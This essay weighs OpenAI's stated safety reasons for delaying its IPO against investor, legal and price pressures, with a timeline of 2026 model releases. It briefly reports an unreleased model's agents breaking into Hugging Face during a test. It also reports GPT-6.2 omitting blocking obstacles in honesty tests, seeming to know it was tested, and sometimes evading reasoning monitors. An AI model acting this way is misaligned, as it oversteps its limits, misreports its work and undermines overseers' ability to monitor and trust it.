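After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which Brockman credited with reviving the company's growth. OpenAI defends this by distinguishing the model in the test from the version customers use. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far more expensive than anything it has done for safety.

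### What the law requires of directors

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, its chair, Bret Taylor, said the new public benefit corporation would have to consider "the interests of both shareholders and the mission" (Fortune, 2025). Directors of such corporations usually have this duty.

The final terms were stricter on safety. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the conditions on which she wouldn't oppose the reorganisation. One requires directors of the business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. California's attorney general obtained similar commitments. A committee of the Foundation's board can also order precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

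Under these terms, OpenAI's directors could defend a costly pause more easily than a dangerous release. Going public wouldn't in itself cancel the commitments or the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't want "to be sued by" Wall Street, but OpenAI made the commitments two years later, and that worry has much less basis now.

A listing would, however, let much smaller shareholders sue over how directors balance different interests. They would have trouble winning a case that a safety pause gave too little weight to shareholders' money, because the directors had promised not to consider that money in such decisions.

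Shareholders of listed companies more often sue over misleading statements, usually after the price has dropped. If a listed OpenAI had promised investors GPT-6.1 for October when it already knew the model was failing its safety tests, they could sue over the promise. They would have a much weaker case if OpenAI had warned them that it might withhold any model on safety grounds. The law gives a listed company a reason to be careful about announcing release dates, but not to release an unsafe model.

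The commitments have two weaknesses. First, they cover only what directors treat as a safety question, and directors can easily treat a decision about the size of the safety team or the start of the next training run as ordinary business. Second, the people applying them have mixed roles. When the commitments took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the business's board.

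Neither weakness depends on whether the shares trade on an exchange, and neither does the risk of being sued for too little caution. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Pressure from a share price

A falling share price can put pressure on managers without a lawsuit or a vote. It reduces the value of employees' pay, makes it more expensive to raise money, and can alarm lenders and suppliers. For example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, so shareholders couldn't stop him from spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. But by November 2022 the shares had lost about three quarters of their value, and he laid off 11,000 people. He kept the project and cut costs elsewhere. A listed OpenAI might likewise stand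 by a decision to withhold a model but save money on something less visible.

Altman also had some reason to single out *newly* public companies. They have no record of meeting their forecasts, and their staff usually can't sell their shares for the first few months, even if the price falls. Anthropic's shares fell sharply in their first two days of trading, though no safety decision explained the fall.

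However, Altman played down this pressure in a Vanity Fair interview recorded the same day as the Fortune one. He said that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after a listing and that the mission would come first. When asked what would happen if the shares fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he replied, "Then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could.

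The two interviews don't quite contradict each other, since someone who can withstand pressure may still prefer to avoid it while working out new procedures. But if investors believe what he told Vanity Fair, they have little reason to accept safety as grounds for the delay, because OpenAI would make the same decisions whether it was public or private.

Competition is probably a stronger pressure than shareholders, and private companies feel it too. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was nine months before its IPO, and Anthropic explained the decision in terms of what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on.

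OpenAI's August pause had the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days before the pause that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. By the time OpenAI paused, Anthropic had already overtaken it in annualised revenue, as ThePrint noted.

Researchers put the opposite pressure on OpenAI, which needs them whether or not it is publicly listed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more of them without the pause. It had already lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior safety staff.

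### How patient private investors are

Unlike a listed company, a private company can choose its shareholders, which is the best reason to expect them to be more tolerant of safety decisions. Altman said in 2025 that plenty of investors liked OpenAI's business but didn't care about its mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money" (Fortune, 2025). Private shareholders also don't see a new price every day, so withholding a single model is less likely to set off a rush to sell.

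But a company can be selective about its investors only while many want to buy. By December, OpenAI had to press its existing shareholders to buy more shares. Investors who can't easily sell also have more reason to complain, because they have no other way to limit their losses.

OpenAI's private investors have put pressure on its nonprofit board before. In November 2023, when OpenAI had no public shareholders, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't simply about safety, but it is the clearest test so far of whether the nonprofit can make a decision that investors dislike, and the nonprofit lost.

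More recently, some shareholders questioned whether Altman should lead the company through its IPO and suggested Taylor as a replacement, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*. They were worried about his private investments, not about caution over safety. Taylor publicly supported Altman. The episode still shows that private investors can put a chief executive's job in question, and most public shareholders rarely achieve more than that.

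Some of OpenAI's private money also has deadlines or conditions. A long pause could delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Quartz reports that SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan to pay for its OpenAI shares and has to repay it in March 2027. SoftBank may refinance the loan, but it has a strong interest in an early listing, which would make its OpenAI shares easier to sell or borrow against.

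The price matters too, because the more investors pay for their shares, the faster revenue has to grow to give them the return they want. OpenAI was asking private investors to be patient, but the high price it sought would make that harder.

OpenAI's cash should last well beyond 2027, so for the next year or so it could refuse investors' demands without running out of money. Staying private also delays scrutiny from public investors, but OpenAI is already preparing to impress them. Brockman has told staff to put revenue first until the planned IPO.

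### Anthropic's listing and what OpenAI would have to disclose

Berkowitz and Phifer noted that Amodei faced the question after Altman's announcement, because Anthropic was still expected to list while he, its chief executive, was calling for slower development. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. No nonprofit controls it as the Foundation controls OpenAI, but a trust with no financial stake has the right to choose some of its directors. If a listing endangers safety decisions, Anthropic took at least as great a risk as OpenAI would have.

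Anthropic's decision to go public doesn't prove that the risk is small. It needed money, was close to breaking even, and had investors who wanted its shares, so it had strong reasons to list whatever the effect on safety. It has also been public for barely two weeks, which is too short to see how its shareholders would react to a long pause.

Anthropic's IPO filing suggests how a company can prepare shareholders for a slowdown. The filing warned that AI may pose existential risks to humanity, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Lawyers include such warnings partly because investors who were told of a risk can't easily claim later that the company hid it. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave, but it gives managers some protection if they slow down and the shares fall. OpenAI could include a similar warning in its own IPO filing.

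An IPO filing must set out a company's main risks, but it doesn't have to include safety test results or a list of accidents. However, a company risks being sued if it describes something as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because the company had warned that outsiders *could* misuse people's data when it allegedly knew they already had. A listed OpenAI would take a similar risk if it wrote that its agents "might" escape from a test after one had already done so.

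A listed company also generally can't give important information to selected investors without publishing it. During the private round OpenAI gave revenue figures only to some investors, and everyone else relied on leaks, including the misleading $70 billion figure. Similarly, according to Ray, OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

The most detailed safety information may come from outside evaluators rather than from the financial reports of public or private companies. In September Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman endorsed the idea. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups can publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.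 Anthropic arranged this access just before its IPO and OpenAI did so while postponing its own, so the choice between public and private made little difference.

On balance, the disclosure rules weaken Altman's case. Staying private spares OpenAI from regularly publishing its losses and contracts, which helps the company but has no obvious safety benefit. A listing would add a moderate amount of public information about risks and make it more dangerous for OpenAI to mislead investors about them.

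### What OpenAI did from August to November

OpenAI made all its important release decisions of 2026 as a private company. Those decisions show whether it acted cautiously when it had the freedom Altman wanted, but not how it would have acted after a listing.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Its business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over its hacking ability | Revenue growing fast, draft IPO filing submitted |
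| 18 August | Said it was pausing some model work | Same |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards | Investors about to propose $1.2 trillion |
| 28 September | Said it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Seeking at least $30 billion |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Revenue flat, round still open |
| 30 November | Proposed shared limits on AI capability | Struggling to complete the round |

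The August delay lasted less than four weeks. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model because it believed the new safeguards reduced the danger enough. In August, it had also begun rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023. Updating them was reasonable, but a company that can change its own standards needs outside checks, whoever owns its shares.

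GPT-6.1 is the best evidence for Altman's claim that private investors will tolerate costly caution. OpenAI gave up an improved product the day before its funding target became public, and no report suggests that investors tried to stop it, though they may not have had time to react.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2. In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. Such actions had been one of the problems with GPT-6.1. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two honesty tests, GPT-6.2 more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra more often seemed to know it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

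OpenAI was cautious in August and September, when revenue was growing quickly, and released a model with mixed results in November, when growth had stopped. Financial pressure could have influenced the November release even without public shareholders. But GPT-6.2 may have met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. The published results don't allow a direct comparison of the two, and a handful of decisions is too few to establish a pattern.

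On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI had similarly said in an earlier policy statement that safety should take priority where it conflicts with faster progress.

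OpenAI gives up nothing under the proposal until other companies accept it, and a shared limit would suit a company whose latest model had disappointed customers. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but objected that its proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game. If the companies agreed, OpenAI would have less reason to stay private. Shareholders worry about a pause mainly because competitors may take customers, and under a shared limit competitors would have to pause too.

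### The June report about the price

A different explanation for the delay appeared before Altman gave his. On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards moving its IPO from 2026 to 2027. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 to list at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He told them that anything below $1 trillion was a nonstarter, according to Quartz's summary. The advisers were also worried about the fall in SpaceX's shares, from $202 to $153 in about a week, and about whether ordinary investors would want OpenAI's shares at a $1 trillion valuation.

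Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, counts three explanations for the same date. The first was whether the company was ready, when Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner. In June the explanation was price, and in September it was safety. Stan adds that this doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. But Friar was aiming for 2027 as early as October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so safety can't be the original reason for the date.

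Safety could still be a reason for OpenAI to remain private. In June the advisers thought the company couldn't get $1 trillion that year. By mid-September private investors were proposing $1.2 trillion, so the obstacle reported in June had shrunk just as Altman began to talk about safety. Over the same three months, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and OpenAI paused some of its own work. These events make it more believable that safety had become a real consideration.

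The price still mattered, though. Public investors might not have valued OpenAI at even $1 trillion after seeing its losses, although a private offer for a small stake had valued it at $1.2 trillion. Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI, so he had little to gain personally from a high price, but a low one would have brought in less money and hurt his staff and existing investors. He may also not want to run a public company. In December 2025 he said he was "0%" excited about doing so, though he was partly in favour of OpenAI going public (Fortune (2025)).

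Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the safety fears valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present problems. Safety is a more attractive reason to give for staying private than a disappointing price, and outsiders can't easily check it because only OpenAI knows which decisions it expects to face.

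Both explanations are probably true. Waiting in 2026 served both safety and a higher price, so the delay doesn't show which mattered more to Altman. He may have to choose between them in 2027. Under the safety argument, OpenAI should keep waiting if it is still struggling to control its newest models, even if investors offer a high price. But it would have no safety reason to stay private if that work were going well and investors would value it at only $900 billion.
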